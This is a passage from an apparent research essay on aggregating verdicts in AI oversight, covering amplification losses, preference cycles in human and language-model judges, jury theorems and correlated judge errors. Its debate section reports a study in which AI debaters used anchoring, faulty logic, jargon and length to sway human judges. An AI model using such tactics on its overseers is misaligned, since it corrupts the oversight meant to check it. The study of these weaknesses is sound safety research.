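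Imitative amplification trains a successor model to reproduce the copies' answers. When those answers conflict, what the successor learns depends on the loss, the measure of error that training is designed to minimise.

Suppose the loss is cross-entropy, a standard choice for models that predict text. If a fraction w(a) of the recorded answers to a question are a, and the successor gives answer a with probability s(a), the average loss is

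L = −Σₐ w(a) log s(a).

The loss is lowest when s(a) = w(a) for every answer. If two thirds of the records are yes and one third are no, the best successor says yes two thirds of the time and has a loss of about 0.64 (using natural logarithms). A successor that says yes 99% of the time has a loss of about 1.54, because the loss heavily penalises giving a low probability to an answer that often occurs.

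With enough data, a flexible enough successor trained with cross-entropy therefore reproduces the mixture of the copies' answers instead of resolving the conflict. Sampling one answer from it is like picking one of the copies at random and adopting its answer.

When statements are logically connected, the format of the records affects whether the successor's answers are consistent. If each record contains one copy's judgments on p, q and "p and q" together, the successor learns three consistent sets of judgments, each with probability 1/3. If each judgment is a separate record, the successor answers yes to p two thirds of the time, to q two thirds of the time and to "p and q" one third of the time. Asked about the three statements in separate runs, it gives inconsistent answers with probability 13/27, or about 48%, although every original copy was consistent. If it always gives the most probable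 answer, it answers yes to p, yes to q and no to "p and q".

Other loss functions combine answers differently. If three copies estimate a cost at 10, 10 and 40 million, a successor that must give one number and minimises squared error will answer 20 million, which no copy proposed. Minimising absolute error gives the median, 10 million. Christiano and colleagues expect that many applications would learn a reward function and train the model to maximise it. This would favour the highest-scoring answer over reproducing the copies' mix of answers. Similar questions arise when a reward model learns from several people.

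Voting before training has a different effect. Suppose each successor learns from the majority answers of three copies of the previous model, with each statement as a separate question. An initial two-thirds probability of accepting p rises to 74%, 83%, 93% and then 98% over four rounds. The same happens to q, while the probability of accepting "p and q" falls from 33% to 2%. The copies become almost unanimous in accepting p, accepting q and rejecting "p and q". These judgments are inconsistent, so any vote that respects unanimity will usually return the contradiction.

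## Experiments on whether a single judge is consistent

A single judge can still give conflicting verdicts, but the one-voter proof assumes that every verdict comes from one fixed ranking. Researchers have tested people's choices for this kind of consistency since the 1950s, and language models' choices more recently. Only some of the reasons verdicts conflict make the proof inapplicable.

### Kinds of inconsistency

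| Pattern | What the judge does | Effect on the one-voter proof |
|---|---|---|
| Stable cycle | Prefers A to B, B to C and C to A every time | It fails, because there is no ranking to copy. |
| Random slips | Has one ranking but sometimes picks the wrong answer | Single verdicts can form a cycle, but repeating each comparison recovers the ranking. |
| Changing rankings | Follows one ranking now and another later | It fails for verdicts from different times, although each ranking is consistent. |
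| Order or framing effects | Changes the verdict when the same answers appear in a different order or wording | It fails, because no ranking of the answers alone explains the verdicts. |
| Consistent bias | Always prefers the longer answer, for example | It holds, although the ranking may be a bad one. |

Repeating each comparison helps to distinguish a judge's slips from changes in the judge's ranking. Suppose a judge ranks three answers in the order A, B, C but slips independently on each comparison with probability e. The three verdicts form a cycle with probability e(1 − e), which is 9% if e is 10%. If the majority of nine verdicts decides each pair, the chance of a cycle falls to about 0.1%.

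Suppose the judge draws a new ranking for every comparison, with ABC, BCA and CAB equally likely. Single verdicts on the three pairs then form a cycle 33% of the time. Taking the majority of nine verdicts per pair raises this to 63%, because the judge favors A over B, B over C and C over A two-thirds of the time each, and more verdicts make those majorities more likely to appear.

Order effects can also produce cycles. A judge who always picks the first answer shown will pick A over B, B over C and C over A if the answers in each pair are shown in that order, and will produce the reverse cycle if the answers in each pair are swapped.

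### Experiments by May and Tversky

May's 1954 experiment tested his idea that people prefer whichever option is better on more criteria. He asked 62 students to compare, in pairs, three imaginary marriage partners who differed in intelligence, looks and wealth. Seventeen students gave cyclic answers, all in the direction his idea predicts. But each student compared each pair only once, so slips could also explain the cycles. A student who ranks the partners ABC would produce the predicted cycle with one slip, while the reverse cycle would take two.

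Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, had people make each choice 20 times. He used five gambles, ranging from a 7/24 chance of winning $5.00 to an 11/24 chance of winning $4.00, with the payoff falling by 25 cents and the probability rising by 1/24 at each step. The cards stated the payoffs in figures but showed the probabilities only as sectors of a disc, which made small differences in probability hard to judge. Tversky expected some people to ignore these small differences and choose the higher payoff when two gambles were close, but to choose the better chance of winning when they were far apart.

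Eighteen Harvard students took a preliminary test, and the eight who showed signs of this pattern went on to the main experiment. Over five weekly sessions, they compared all ten pairs repeatedly, with other gambles mixed in to make earlier answers harder to remember. For six of the eight, the majority choices contained a cycle, and Tversky's test showed a significant violation of transitivity for five. One participant took the higher payoff in 75% to 85% of choices between neighbouring gambles, but chose the $4.00 gamble over the $5.00 one 85% of the time.

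Another participant described almost exactly the rule Tversky had in mind. When asked whether the rule could make his choices intransitive, he didn't think so but wasn't sure.

A debate judge could follow the same kind of rule, choosing the more accurate answer unless the accuracy scores differ by only one point, and then choosing the more useful one. Suppose answers A, B and C score 7, 8 and 9 for accuracy and 9, 6 and 3 for usefulness. The judge prefers A to B and B to C for usefulness, but prefers C to A for accuracy. Unlike May's explanation, this one needs only two criteria.

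In Tversky's second experiment, 15 students, selected from 36 by a similar test, chose between college applicants. About 31% of the triples of applicants produced a cycle. Tversky estimated that the figure would have been 20% if each student had a single ranking and sometimes departed from it.

Tversky selected both the people and the options to produce cycles, and he did not claim that people's preferences are generally intransitive. Of another 36 students, 13 met his screening criterion with the original gambles, but only six did when the gambles differed more in probability.

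### One person as an electorate

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, argue that a person whose majority choices form a cycle may never have had cyclic preferences. In their example, a student repeatedly offers his adviser a choice between two of three meeting places. She always picks the nearer one, but she teaches in a different building on each of three days. Her rankings by distance are ABC on Monday, BCA on Wednesday and CAB on Friday. Over many weeks, she picks A over B, B over C and C over A two thirds of the time each, the same majorities as in Condorcet's example.

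Their mixture model generalises this. At each moment a person holds one transitive ranking, but the ranking can vary from moment to moment. The probability of choosing A over B is

P(A over B) = the total probability of all rankings that place A above B.

The model implies the limit that the cyclic judge in the debate game broke, which is called the triangle inequality:

P(A over B) + P(B over C) + P(C over A) ≤ 2.

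The same limit applies to the reverse cycle and to every other set of three options. With up to five options and forced choices, the probabilities fit the mixture model if and only if they meet all these limits. With six or more options, they must also meet further conditions. The adviser's probabilities add up to exactly 2, so she passes.

Tversky instead tested whether a person's majority choices form a ranking. A person can pass either test and fail the other. Regenwetter and colleagues describe a second adviser who picks A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time and A over C 70% of the time. His majority choices form the ranking ABC. But he picks C over A 30% of the time, and 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.3 = 2.1 is above the limit of 2, so no mixture of rankings can explain his choices.

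One of Tversky's participants shows the opposite pattern. Among the $5.00, $4.50 and $4.00 gambles (A, B and C), this participant chose A over B 65% of the time, B over C 55% and C over A 75%. The majority choices form a cycle, but the three rates add up to only 1.95. Someone who ranked the gambles ABC 25% of the time, BCA 30%, CAB 40% and CBA 5% would choose at exactly these rates.

Regenwetter and colleagues applied their test to 107 sets of choices from earlier studies, including May's. Twelve sets broke the model's limits, but only four did so by a statistically significant amount, about as many as chance would produce. They also report that Iverson and Falmagne reanalysed Tversky's main experiment in 1985 and found only one of the cyclic patterns significant.

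Researchers still dispute Tversky's findings. According to *Risky decision making*, later studies did not reproduce his pattern, and mixtures of transitive preferences could explain his data. But Ranyard and Taylor review six replications in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences* and find that many individuals' majority choices are intransitive in predictable ways.

This disagreement matters less for a scheme with a single overseer than for psychology. If the mixture model is right, the overseer is rational at every moment, but training combines verdicts from many moments, so one person's verdicts are still aggregated like the votes of an electorate.

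A person can pass the triangle test without having a mixture of rankings. Someone whose preferences form a stable cycle, but who follows them only two thirds of the time, would produce the same percentages as the adviser. The 107 sets also pool answers from different people, so they provide little evidence about how consistent any one person is.

Birnbaum (2011) points out in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference* that the approach assumes a person draws from the mixture on each choice. If the adviser redrew her ranking for each choice, three choices would form a cycle a third of the time, but they never would if she made all three on the same day with the same ranking. An overseer whose ranking changes slowly could therefore avoid some cycles by making related comparisons in one sitting.

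### Repeating the same judgment

A simpler check is to ask a judge to label the same item again. Recent studies have done this with language models, including *Rating Roulette* (2025), which had models judge the same items three times. On MTBench, a set of conversations, the most reliable model, Qwen 3, gave the same verdict all three times in only 61.3% of cases. The study also measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Its threshold for reliable ratings is 0.8. Qwen 3 scored 0.563, and Llama 3.1 scored 0.265.

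Such variation can still leave an average ranking largely intact. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, used GPT-4o mini as a judge and ran each evaluation ten times on 200 cases per task. The average scores were precise enough to separate strong models from weak ones, but their uncertainty was about as large as the typical gap between neighbours in the ranking, so the order of models with close scores was unreliable.

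A judge that gives the same labels on repeated trials can still judge badly, so *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) measures repeatability separately from agreement with people. A repeatable judge can also have cyclic preferences, because it can choose A over B, B over C, and C over A on every trial.

### Cycles in language-model judges

*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) tested whether each of two models judged consistently. Each model compared three systems' answers to the same instruction, two at a time. The researchers presented each pair twice in each order and averaged the resulting preferences.

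With GPT-4-Turbo as judge, 4.0% to 8.5% of instructions produced intransitive preferences, and the rate was highest when the three systems were similar in quality. With the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo, the rate was 20.9% to 22.9%. Tossing a fair coin for each pair would give cycles 25% of the time, so the weaker judge was only slightly more consistent than chance.

The order in which the judges saw the answers explains much of this inconsistency. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, swapping the order changed at least one of the three preferences on over 96% of instructions. But GPT-4-Turbo also produced cycles on instructions where order changed none of its preferences, so position was not the only cause. Asking the judges to reason step by step reduced their position bias but led to more intransitive preferences.

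When Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's preferences over all the instructions, they no longer found any cycles among the 20 systems they compared. The strengths of the preferences were still inconsistent, however. GPT-4-Turbo's answers tied with GPT-4o's, for example, but beat Claude 3 Opus's 72% of the time, while GPT-4o's beat them 68% of the time. This matters if developers rank systems by their results against a single opponent, because only 20% of the systems kept the same rank whichever of the 20 was the opponent.

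*Utility Engineering* (2025) finds that preference cycles become rarer as models become more capable, and *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) concludes from earlier research that weaker judges are less transitive. But newer judges are not always more consistent. On long-form answers, *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports cycle rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5.

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ELSPR*, tried to make judges more consistent by filtering their training data. Qwen2.5-Max compared many pairs of answers in both orders, and a pair counted as a tie if the verdict changed with the order. The researchers then found groups of answers connected by cycles, ranked the answers in each group by number of wins, and removed the verdicts that contradicted the ranking, which left about 80% of the data.

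A smaller model trained on all the data placed 64.3% of answers in such groups, while the same model trained on the filtered data placed 50.5%. Removing a random 20% of the data did not produce a similar improvement. Filtering raised agreement with human raters only from 66.5% to 67.1%, so it mostly improved consistency rather than accuracy.

These percentages count answers instead of triples and include some ties, so they are not comparable with those of Xu and colleagues. Suppose a judge ranks seven answers consistently, except that the last beats the first. That one verdict puts all seven answers in a cycle, so the measure is 100%, although only five of the 35 triples form a cycle.

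The filter is also an aggregation rule. Ranking answers by their number of wins resolves cycles but, like the Borda count, violates independence of irrelevant alternatives. The trained judge may rank answers more consistently, but the filter's designers partly chose that ranking.

### Tests of newer models

In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.2, between January and April 2026. The models read two short descriptions of wrongdoing and picked the worse one. Each wrongdoing violated one of seven moral principles, such as fairness or loyalty, which gave 21 pairs of principles. The researchers presented each pair at six levels of severity and in both orders, which gave 12 sets of choices per model and 60 in total. They read the probability of each choice directly from the model instead of estimating it from repeated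 answers.

| Test | Requirement | Sets that passed |
|---|---|---|
| One ranking | Each choice follows the ranking at least 50% of the time | 36 of 60 |
| One ranking, high certainty | Each choice follows the ranking at least 90% of the time | 8 of 60 |
| Mixture model | The probabilities fit a mixture of rankings | 13 of 60 |

Chance would produce far fewer than 36 sets that fit a single ranking, since coin tosses on 21 pairs do so only about once in 400 sets. GPT-5.2 was the most consistent, passing the first test on ten of its 12 sets and the second on six. But overall, 24 sets did not fit any single ranking, and most of the 36 that did left some choices uncertain.

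Presenting the same pairs in reverse order changed the ranking, or the way the choices departed from a consistent ranking, in 26 of 30 cases. In one case, Grok ranked physical harm as the worst violation in the original order and the second least serious in the reverse order. The descriptions stayed the same, so their moral content cannot explain the difference.

Averaging hid these problems. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models passed both the basic one-ranking test and the mixture test, but the averaged rankings matched none of the individual sets. Combining verdicts can therefore produce a ranking that the judge does not follow in any one setting.

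The tests ran with reasoning turned off and used only the first word or number of each response, so they do not show how the models would judge after thinking. The severity levels also used different descriptions, which a model could have good reason to rank differently.

In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) asked whether random noise around a single ranking could explain such results. They tested seven open-weight models on four tasks: choosing the funnier joke, the person a runaway car should hit, the larger city, and the isotope with the longer half-life. Each task had 50 items, and the models compared every pair repeatedly, in both orders and with four versions of the question.

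Suppose each item has one underlying score plus independent noise. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A should beat C at least as often as A beats B or B beats C, whichever is more frequent. In nearly all cases, the language models broke this rule more than the noise assumption allowed, even when the researchers fixed both the order and the wording. In one cycle, gpt-oss-20b chose to sacrifice an athlete rather than an executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

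Chawla and colleagues then fitted a model that allowed for up to five rankings and random choices. In most cases it predicted unseen comparisons at least as well as a single ranking did, with the largest gains on the half-life and car tasks. A judge could have several rankings even on a factual question. For example, DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third by population in two of its rankings but 41st in the main one.

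Wasson and colleagues found that most sets did not fit a mixture, which seems to conflict with these results, but they required an exact fit. Chawla and colleagues asked whether several rankings plus noise predicted choices better than one ranking. Both studies found that one stable ranking often fails to describe a model's choices. Neither shows that a model contains several sets of values, and Chawla and colleagues say that noise affecting several items together could look the same in their data.

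### Cognitive biases in debate judges

Debate adds a further risk, because debaters can try to change how a judge sees the same evidence. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four detective stories. In each six-turn debate, two language models accused different suspects, only one of whom was guilty. The researchers wrote 68 versions of the debates. Four were ordinary, and in the other 64 one side used one of four tactics: anchoring the judge on an early claim, using faulty logic, adding technical jargon or arguing at greater length. The side accusing the true culprit used the tactic in half of those 64 versions, and the other side used it in the rest.

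The analysis covered 369 people, each of whom judged one debate and received a bonus for naming the culprit. The tactics moved verdicts towards the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points on average, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.9 to 14.2. The side that spoke first won 67% of the time when it used a tactic and 50% when its opponent did. The 8.6-point shift is about half of that difference. Estimates for individual tactics ranged from 7.1 points for faulty logic to 11.1 for length, but none was statistically significant alone.

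Only 30% of participants correctly identified the side using a tactic. They picked that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Participants whose explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest, but this does not show that telling judges to focus on such evidence would help.

The study also reports that judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% of the time when it spoke second. Speaking order alone may not explain this difference, because the order was fixed within each story. The comparison is therefore also between two different pairs of stories, which may have differed in difficulty.

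The researchers kept an altered debate only if it moved at least one of six model judges towards the side using the tactic and moved none away, so a typical attempt at manipulation might have less effect than the main result suggests. They also told the debaters which tactics to use, so the study does not show whether debaters would learn them in training.

Whether such a bias breaks the one-voter proof depends on what counts as an option. If the options are the two suspects, the judge has no fixed ranking, because their choice can change with the wording of the arguments. If each option is a suspect together with the case against them, the same judge may be consistent, always ranking longer or more technical cases higher. Training could then copy a consistent ranking based on the wrong thing, and neither repeating questions nor testing for cycles would reveal the error. Each participant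 judged only one debate, so the study cannot show how consistent any of them were.

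## Experiments with several judges or several models

Most experiments on panels of judges concern pooling evidence about a question that has a correct answer. The main theory behind such panels is Condorcet's jury theorem, which treats votes as evidence about that answer, whereas Arrow's theorem is about reconciling the preferences of people who want different things.

### The jury theorem

The theorem assumes that judges err independently and are each right with the same probability p, above one half. When an odd number n of them choose between two answers, the majority is right with probability

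P = Σₖ C(n, k) pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, where k runs over the whole numbers greater than n/2.

This probability rises with n and approaches 1. If each judge is independently right 60% of the time, a majority of three is right 64.8% of the time, a majority of nine 73.3% and a majority of 101 about 98%. With more judges, the share who are right tends to be closer to 60%, so a wrong majority becomes less likely.

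The theorem only applies to decisions that can be correct or incorrect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) notes that the existence of a correct answer is more controversial for values and preferences than for beliefs. If two people disagree about how much risk a transit system should accept, there may be no correct answer that their votes could be evidence for.

Independence is the harder assumption to meet. Judges who never speak to each other can still make the same mistakes, because they share evidence, concepts and methods. In debate, all the judges read the same transcript, so one persuasive falsehood can mislead them all.

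Suppose 80% of debates are ordinary and each judge is right about them 75% of the time, while 20% are misleading and each judge is right about them only 30% of the time. Within each kind of debate, the judges err independently. One judge is then right 66% of the time overall, a majority of three 72% and a majority of nine 78%. As the panel grows, its accuracy approaches 80% instead of 100%, because larger panels are more likely to get the misleading debates wrong. The encyclopedia therefore rejects the conclusion that very large groups are infallible, but calls it more plausible that larger groups are more reliable than smaller ones.

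### People judging debates alone and in groups

Carro and colleagues tested single judges and groups, collecting 507 human judgments. They wrote 100 pairs of statements on ten scientific and technological topics, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror-image molecules. One statement in each pair was true. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement over three rounds. Each participant read one debate and chose a statement before and after reading it.

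For comparison, some participants questioned a single AI adviser that defended one statement, which might be the false one. Others read a debate and then answered a different question on the same topic. The table gives the percentage of correct choices.

| Condition | Before | After debate or advice | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge, debate | 41.3 | 57.6 | |
| One judge, debate, different final question | 50.6 | 58.4 | |
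| One judge, lone adviser | 51.3 | 48.8 | |
| Majority vote of three | 43.1 | 62.5 | |
| Vote of three, weighted by confidence | 45.8 | 65.3 | |
| Discussion among people | 52.0 | 63.0 | 62.2 |
| Discussion with two language models | 50.5 | 54.3 | 57.1 |

The rise for single judges who read a debate was statistically significant. Of the 92 people in that condition, 19 switched to the true statement and 4 switched away from it. The rises under both voting rules were also significant.

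Carro and colleagues later formed 72 groups of three from people who had read the same debate in three of the conditions, and calculated what each group would have decided if it had voted. Weighted voting gave the right answer for 47 groups, and simple majority voting for 45.

Most of the rise in the voting rows comes from the debate rather than the vote. Across the three conditions that supplied the voters, about 58.6% of people were right after the debate. Three independent judges with that accuracy would reach a correct majority 62.8% of the time, close to the 62.5% in the table. But with only 72 groups, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points either way, and the groups used only 216 of the 324 people available.

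The judges' starting beliefs mattered more than the voting rule. Under majority voting, groups in which most members began with a true belief about the general topic chose correctly 83.3% of the time after the debate. Debate raised the accuracy of groups in which most members began with a false belief from 19.4% to 41.7%, which was still worse than guessing.

When groups of two to four people talked for three to ten minutes with a neutral coordinator, their accuracy hardly changed, although their average confidence rose from 65.8 to 71.1 out of 100. Talking with two language models, each assigned to defend one of the statements, raised accuracy slightly, but the increase was not significant.

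### Language models judging in groups

Without special instructions, the stronger language models already answered most questions correctly before reading a debate. Reading one raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop just short of statistical significance. To create judges that could be wrong, Carro and colleagues instructed each model to hold either a true or a false belief about the topic. They then built panels of three or seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 in which one belief had one more judge than the other.

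Larger panels were not significantly more accurate. After the debate, majority voting was right 53.8% of the time with three judges and 56.3% with seven. With weighted voting, accuracy rose from 55.3% to 62.1%, but the seven-judge panels had scored 63.1% before reading the debate.

The design gave larger panels little chance to improve accuracy. In the three-judge panels, judges with the true belief were right 97.1% of the time after the debate, and judges with the false belief only 3.9%. The vote therefore mostly reflected which belief the majority held, and the researchers gave each belief the majority equally often. The experiment shows that voting preserves a bias most judges share, but it is weaker evidence about panels whose members make unrelated mistakes.

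When the copies discussed the debate, they moved towards the majority. In three-judge panels with no consensus requirement, judges in the minority changed their answer 25.1% of the time, compared with 8.2% for judges in the majority, and minority judges gave up a correct answer more often than they adopted one. When the panel had to reach a consensus, the figures were 53.8% and 5.1%, and accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%.

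Mixed panels of seven judges, drawn from five models and each given a different demographic persona, improved from 58.3% to 64.3% during discussion, while panels of seven copies of one model fell from 50.9% to 48.1%. Because the mixed panels varied both the models and the personas, the experiment does not show which of these helped. It also did not test voting in mixed panels. The debaters defended statements they had been assigned, so the results do not show how a panel would fare against debaters trained to find its weaknesses, which is the danger that motivates the theoretical case for juries.

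### How many votes a panel is worth

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* measured how far models share their errors. Nine models from seven developers classified pairs of sentences by whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Each pair already had labels from 100 people, and the most common label counted as correct. The study calculated the correlation between every two models' errors on 1,000 pairs, and the average was 0.391.

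The study converts this into a number of effective votes, meaning the number of independent judges whose average error would vary as much as the panel's. By the formula for the variance of a jury's error, n judges whose errors have an average correlation r provide

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

effective votes. Nine judges with r = 0.391 provide 9/4.128, or about 2.18. Three judges with the same correlation would give 1.68, five would give 1.95 and a hundred would give 2.52. The number can never exceed 1/r, which is about 2.56.

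The study repeated the measurement on two more sets of language questions and on RewardBench, where judges choose the better of two responses. It also simulated how often the majority would be right if the same judges made their errors independently, allowing for some questions being harder than others.

| Questions | Best single judge | Majority of nine | Majority if errors were independent | Effective votes |
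|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (three labels) | 71.8% | 72.0% | 94.0% | 2.18 |
| SNLI (three labels) | 84.2% | 77.7% | 91.7% | 2.35 |
| AlphaNLI (two options) | 91.2% | 88.7% | 96.3% | 2.48 |
| RewardBench (two options) | 95.5% | 92.7% | 99.5% | 1.99 |

The best single judge beat the panel on three of the four sets and nearly tied with it on the fourth. This comparison favours the single judge somewhat, because finding the best one requires knowing the correct answers. A developer who picked one of the nine judges at random for the MNLI questions would average about 67.5% accuracy, so the panel still gives some protection against choosing a poor judge.

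When all nine models gave the same MNLI label, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas equally accurate but independent judges would almost never be wrong when unanimous. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456. Choosing models from different developers helped little, and the two most similar judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different developers. More elaborate ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors. Panels of people did better when measured in effective votes, with an estimated 4.0 to 5.8 from ten labels.

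*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) shows that a panel with more effective votes is not necessarily more accurate. On 400 RewardBench questions, five small open-weight models had 2.77 effective votes, and their majority was right 70.5% of the time. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 had only 1.41 effective votes, but their majority was right 93.3% of the time. These three stronger models made few errors but tended to make them on the same questions, with a correlation of 0.56. Combining small and large models raised the number of effective votes to 3.83 but lowered accuracy slightly, to 91.5%. On a second set of questions, about safety, however, a combined panel was the most accurate of those tested.

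Shared errors can also mislead developers who use a panel to compare two systems. If ten judges vote on 100 pairs of responses, their 1,000 votes are not 1,000 independent pieces of evidence. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew sets of 100 pairs. For one type of question, in 28% of the sets, treating the votes as independent produced a statistically significant difference that disappeared when each pair counted once.

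### Juries of small models

*SLMJury* tested whether small models could replace large ones as judges. Sixteen models, none with more than 14 billion parameters, received a question, a reference answer and a student model's solution, and judged whether the solution was correct. The questions covered mathematics, science and everyday reasoning. The best single judge, Phi-4, correctly judged 89.55% of 64,824 solutions.

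The study then formed all ten possible juries of three from the top five judges. Their accuracy ranged from 88.82% to 89.61%, so the best jury beat Phi-4 by 0.06 percentage points, or about 39 solutions, but cost three times as much to run. When three judges criticised each other's verdicts over several rounds, every group did worse than its strongest member alone, by at least 0.69 points in the cases the study describes.

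Results on other tasks are similar. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) formed three juries that each took the median of several scores, and none reliably beat the best single judge on any task. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), eight models predicted whether people would prefer one response, prefer the other or call it a tie. Their majority vote matched people's choices only about half the time, and a single small model trained on human preferences did better.

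### Why accuracy cannot reveal a cycle

Most of these experiments ask a panel to choose between two options and compare its choice with a known answer. Preferences between only two options cannot form a cycle, so the experiments measure how often the panel is right, but not whether its verdicts are consistent with one another. The MNLI and SNLI questions have three possible labels, but each judge names only one. If four judges choose "implies", three "neither" and two "contradicts", the votes do not show whether a majority of the nine would prefer "implies" or "neither" if "contradicts" were unavailable.

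The existing data from the human experiment cannot answer the question either, because each participant judged only one debate and a cycle requires several verdicts from the same person.

Researchers have searched directly for cycles in related settings. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) treats performance measures, such as accuracy and running time, as voters that rank language models. For 51 of 57 exam subjects, it found three measures whose majority verdicts on some three models formed a cycle. But there are 20 ways to choose three of the six measures, and each can be tried on many sets of three models, so finding at least one cycle does not mean that cycles are common. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that with randomly drawn preferences and at least three voters, the chance of at least one cycle approaches 1 as the number of responses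 grows. A useful experiment would therefore report what share of the sets of three models or responses form cycles.

Some researchers already use several models as a jury on pairwise comparisons. *Who can we trust?* (2026), for example, describes cycles as a pervasive problem in earlier work and aims to get a more stable result by estimating how reliable each judge's comparisons are. Testing whether a single overseer escapes Arrow's theorem would instead require comparing the cycles in individual judges' preferences with those in the panel's.

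### A direct test

The following design is a reconstruction that combines parts of these studies.

1. Choose nine judges and keep the same nine throughout. If different people compare A with B and B with C, a cycle may come only from the change of judges.
2. Write 500 questions with three candidate answers each. Some should have a correct answer, and others should require weighing accuracy, harmlessness and usefulness.
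3. Record a debate for each pair of answers, and a second version with the speaking order reversed. Show every judge the same transcripts.
4. Ask each judge to pick a winner in all three pairs, and repeat the comparisons later to separate slips from stable preferences.
5. Check whether each judge's three verdicts form a ranking, then do the same for the majority's verdicts.

Each question then has one of four results:

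| Individual judges | Majority | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| All have rankings | Ranking | Combining the verdicts caused no inconsistency. |
| All have rankings | Cycle | The panel has a cycle that any one of its members would have avoided. |
| Some have cycles | Ranking | The panel is more consistent than some of its members. |
| Some have cycles | Cycle | Removing the cyclic judges and counting again would help to show the source. |

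Chance gives two useful baselines. If all nine judges toss a coin for every pair, the majority's verdicts form a cycle 25% of the time, the same rate as for one judge tossing coins. If each judge instead has a consistent ranking drawn at random, the majority's verdicts form a cycle on about 7.8% of questions, or 39 out of 500, even though no individual judge's verdicts do.

GPT-4-Turbo, acting as a single judge, matched that rate in some of Xu and colleagues' tests, so one inconsistent overseer may produce about as many cycles as a panel of nine consistent judges who disagree at random. The experiment would compare the two by treating each of the nine judges in turn as the only overseer.

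Real judges do not disagree at random, and the errors they share can make majority cycles less common. If the nine judges all have the same ranking on half the questions and independent random rankings on the rest, the majority forms a cycle on only 3.9% of questions. A panel whose members think alike behaves more like a single judge, but it also provides less evidence about the truth. A more diverse panel could be more accurate on factual questions but produce more cycles on questions of value, so the experiment needs both kinds of question.

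With more than three answers, the experiment could use a measure that *Can LLMs Rank?* applies to models that prioritise patients and homeless households. If answer i wins sᵢ of its comparisons, the number of cyclic triples among m answers is

T = C(m, 3) − Σᵢ C(sᵢ, 2).

Suppose five answers win 3, 3, 2, 1 and 1 comparisons. In 3 + 3 + 1 = 7 of the ten triples, one answer beats the other two, so the remaining three triples are cyclic. Five answers can produce at most five cyclic triples, which gives a consistency score of 1 − 3/5 = 0.4. The same study found that Llama had the fewest cycles within a run, but Qwen's rankings changed least between runs.

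Nine copies of one model could also serve as the panel, which would test the claim that copies amount to one voter. Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model may contain a "parliament of thoughts" because it learns from millions of authors with incompatible values. On questions about whom a runaway car should hit, their statistical model needed the equivalent of nearly five rankings to describe DeepSeek-R1 14B's choices, but only one for Gemma 4 31B. They collected each comparison in a separate run, so they inferred the rankings without observing any one copy's full set of choices. In the panel test, each copy would have to make all three comparisons in one run, because otherwise nobody could tell whether a cycle came from one inconsistent copy or from several consistent ones.

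A second version could use linked statements instead of rankings. Each judge would say whether a city can afford a transit line, whether enough people will use it, and whether both are true. *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (2014) uses "integrity constraint" for a rule that a set of answers must satisfy, such as accepting the third statement exactly when accepting the first two. The experiment would count how often every judge satisfies the rule but the majority answers break it. These statements can have known answers, so this version could measure accuracy and consistency on the same questions. It would also suit amplification if half the copies received all three statements together and the other half received each in a separate run, as might happen when a human splits up the question.

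## Observation of real pipelines: who the single overseer is in practice

In real training pipelines, the overseer is usually a reward model fitted to many people's comparisons, a language model that rates other models' answers, or a document that a company's staff wrote together. It is rarely one person. Each of these is used to produce one verdict at a time, so it looks like a single overseer, but whether it behaves like a single voter depends on the judgments and data used to make it.

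### Who supplies the labels

In early studies of feedback training, researchers hired raters through crowdwork sites and outsourcing firms. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, a position paper by Vincent Conitzer and colleagues, lists Mechanical Turk, Upwork, Scale AI, Lionbridge and platforms that researchers built. People who take such work are not a representative sample of the people a model will affect.

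The overseers in the debate and amplification experiments described earlier included a small neural network, a hand-written program and several hundred recruited people. None of these studies relied on one person, and full-scale training would need far more verdicts than one person could give.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) describes a pool of 475 raters, recruited through Prolific, who judged whether sentences written by the company's Gemini models were accurate. The researchers screened them for general competence but not for skill at checking facts. After the researchers capped the number of ratings used from each person, the 1,918 sentences had an average of 5.5 ratings each. The most common rating became the label, and a tie counted as "inaccurate".

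Individual ratings were correct 75.1% of the time, and the merged labels 80.6%. If the raters had made their mistakes independently, a majority of five would have been right about 90% of the time. Merging produced only a little over a third of the increase from 75.1% to 90%, probably because many raters were wrong about the same sentences, though the rule for ties may also have contributed.

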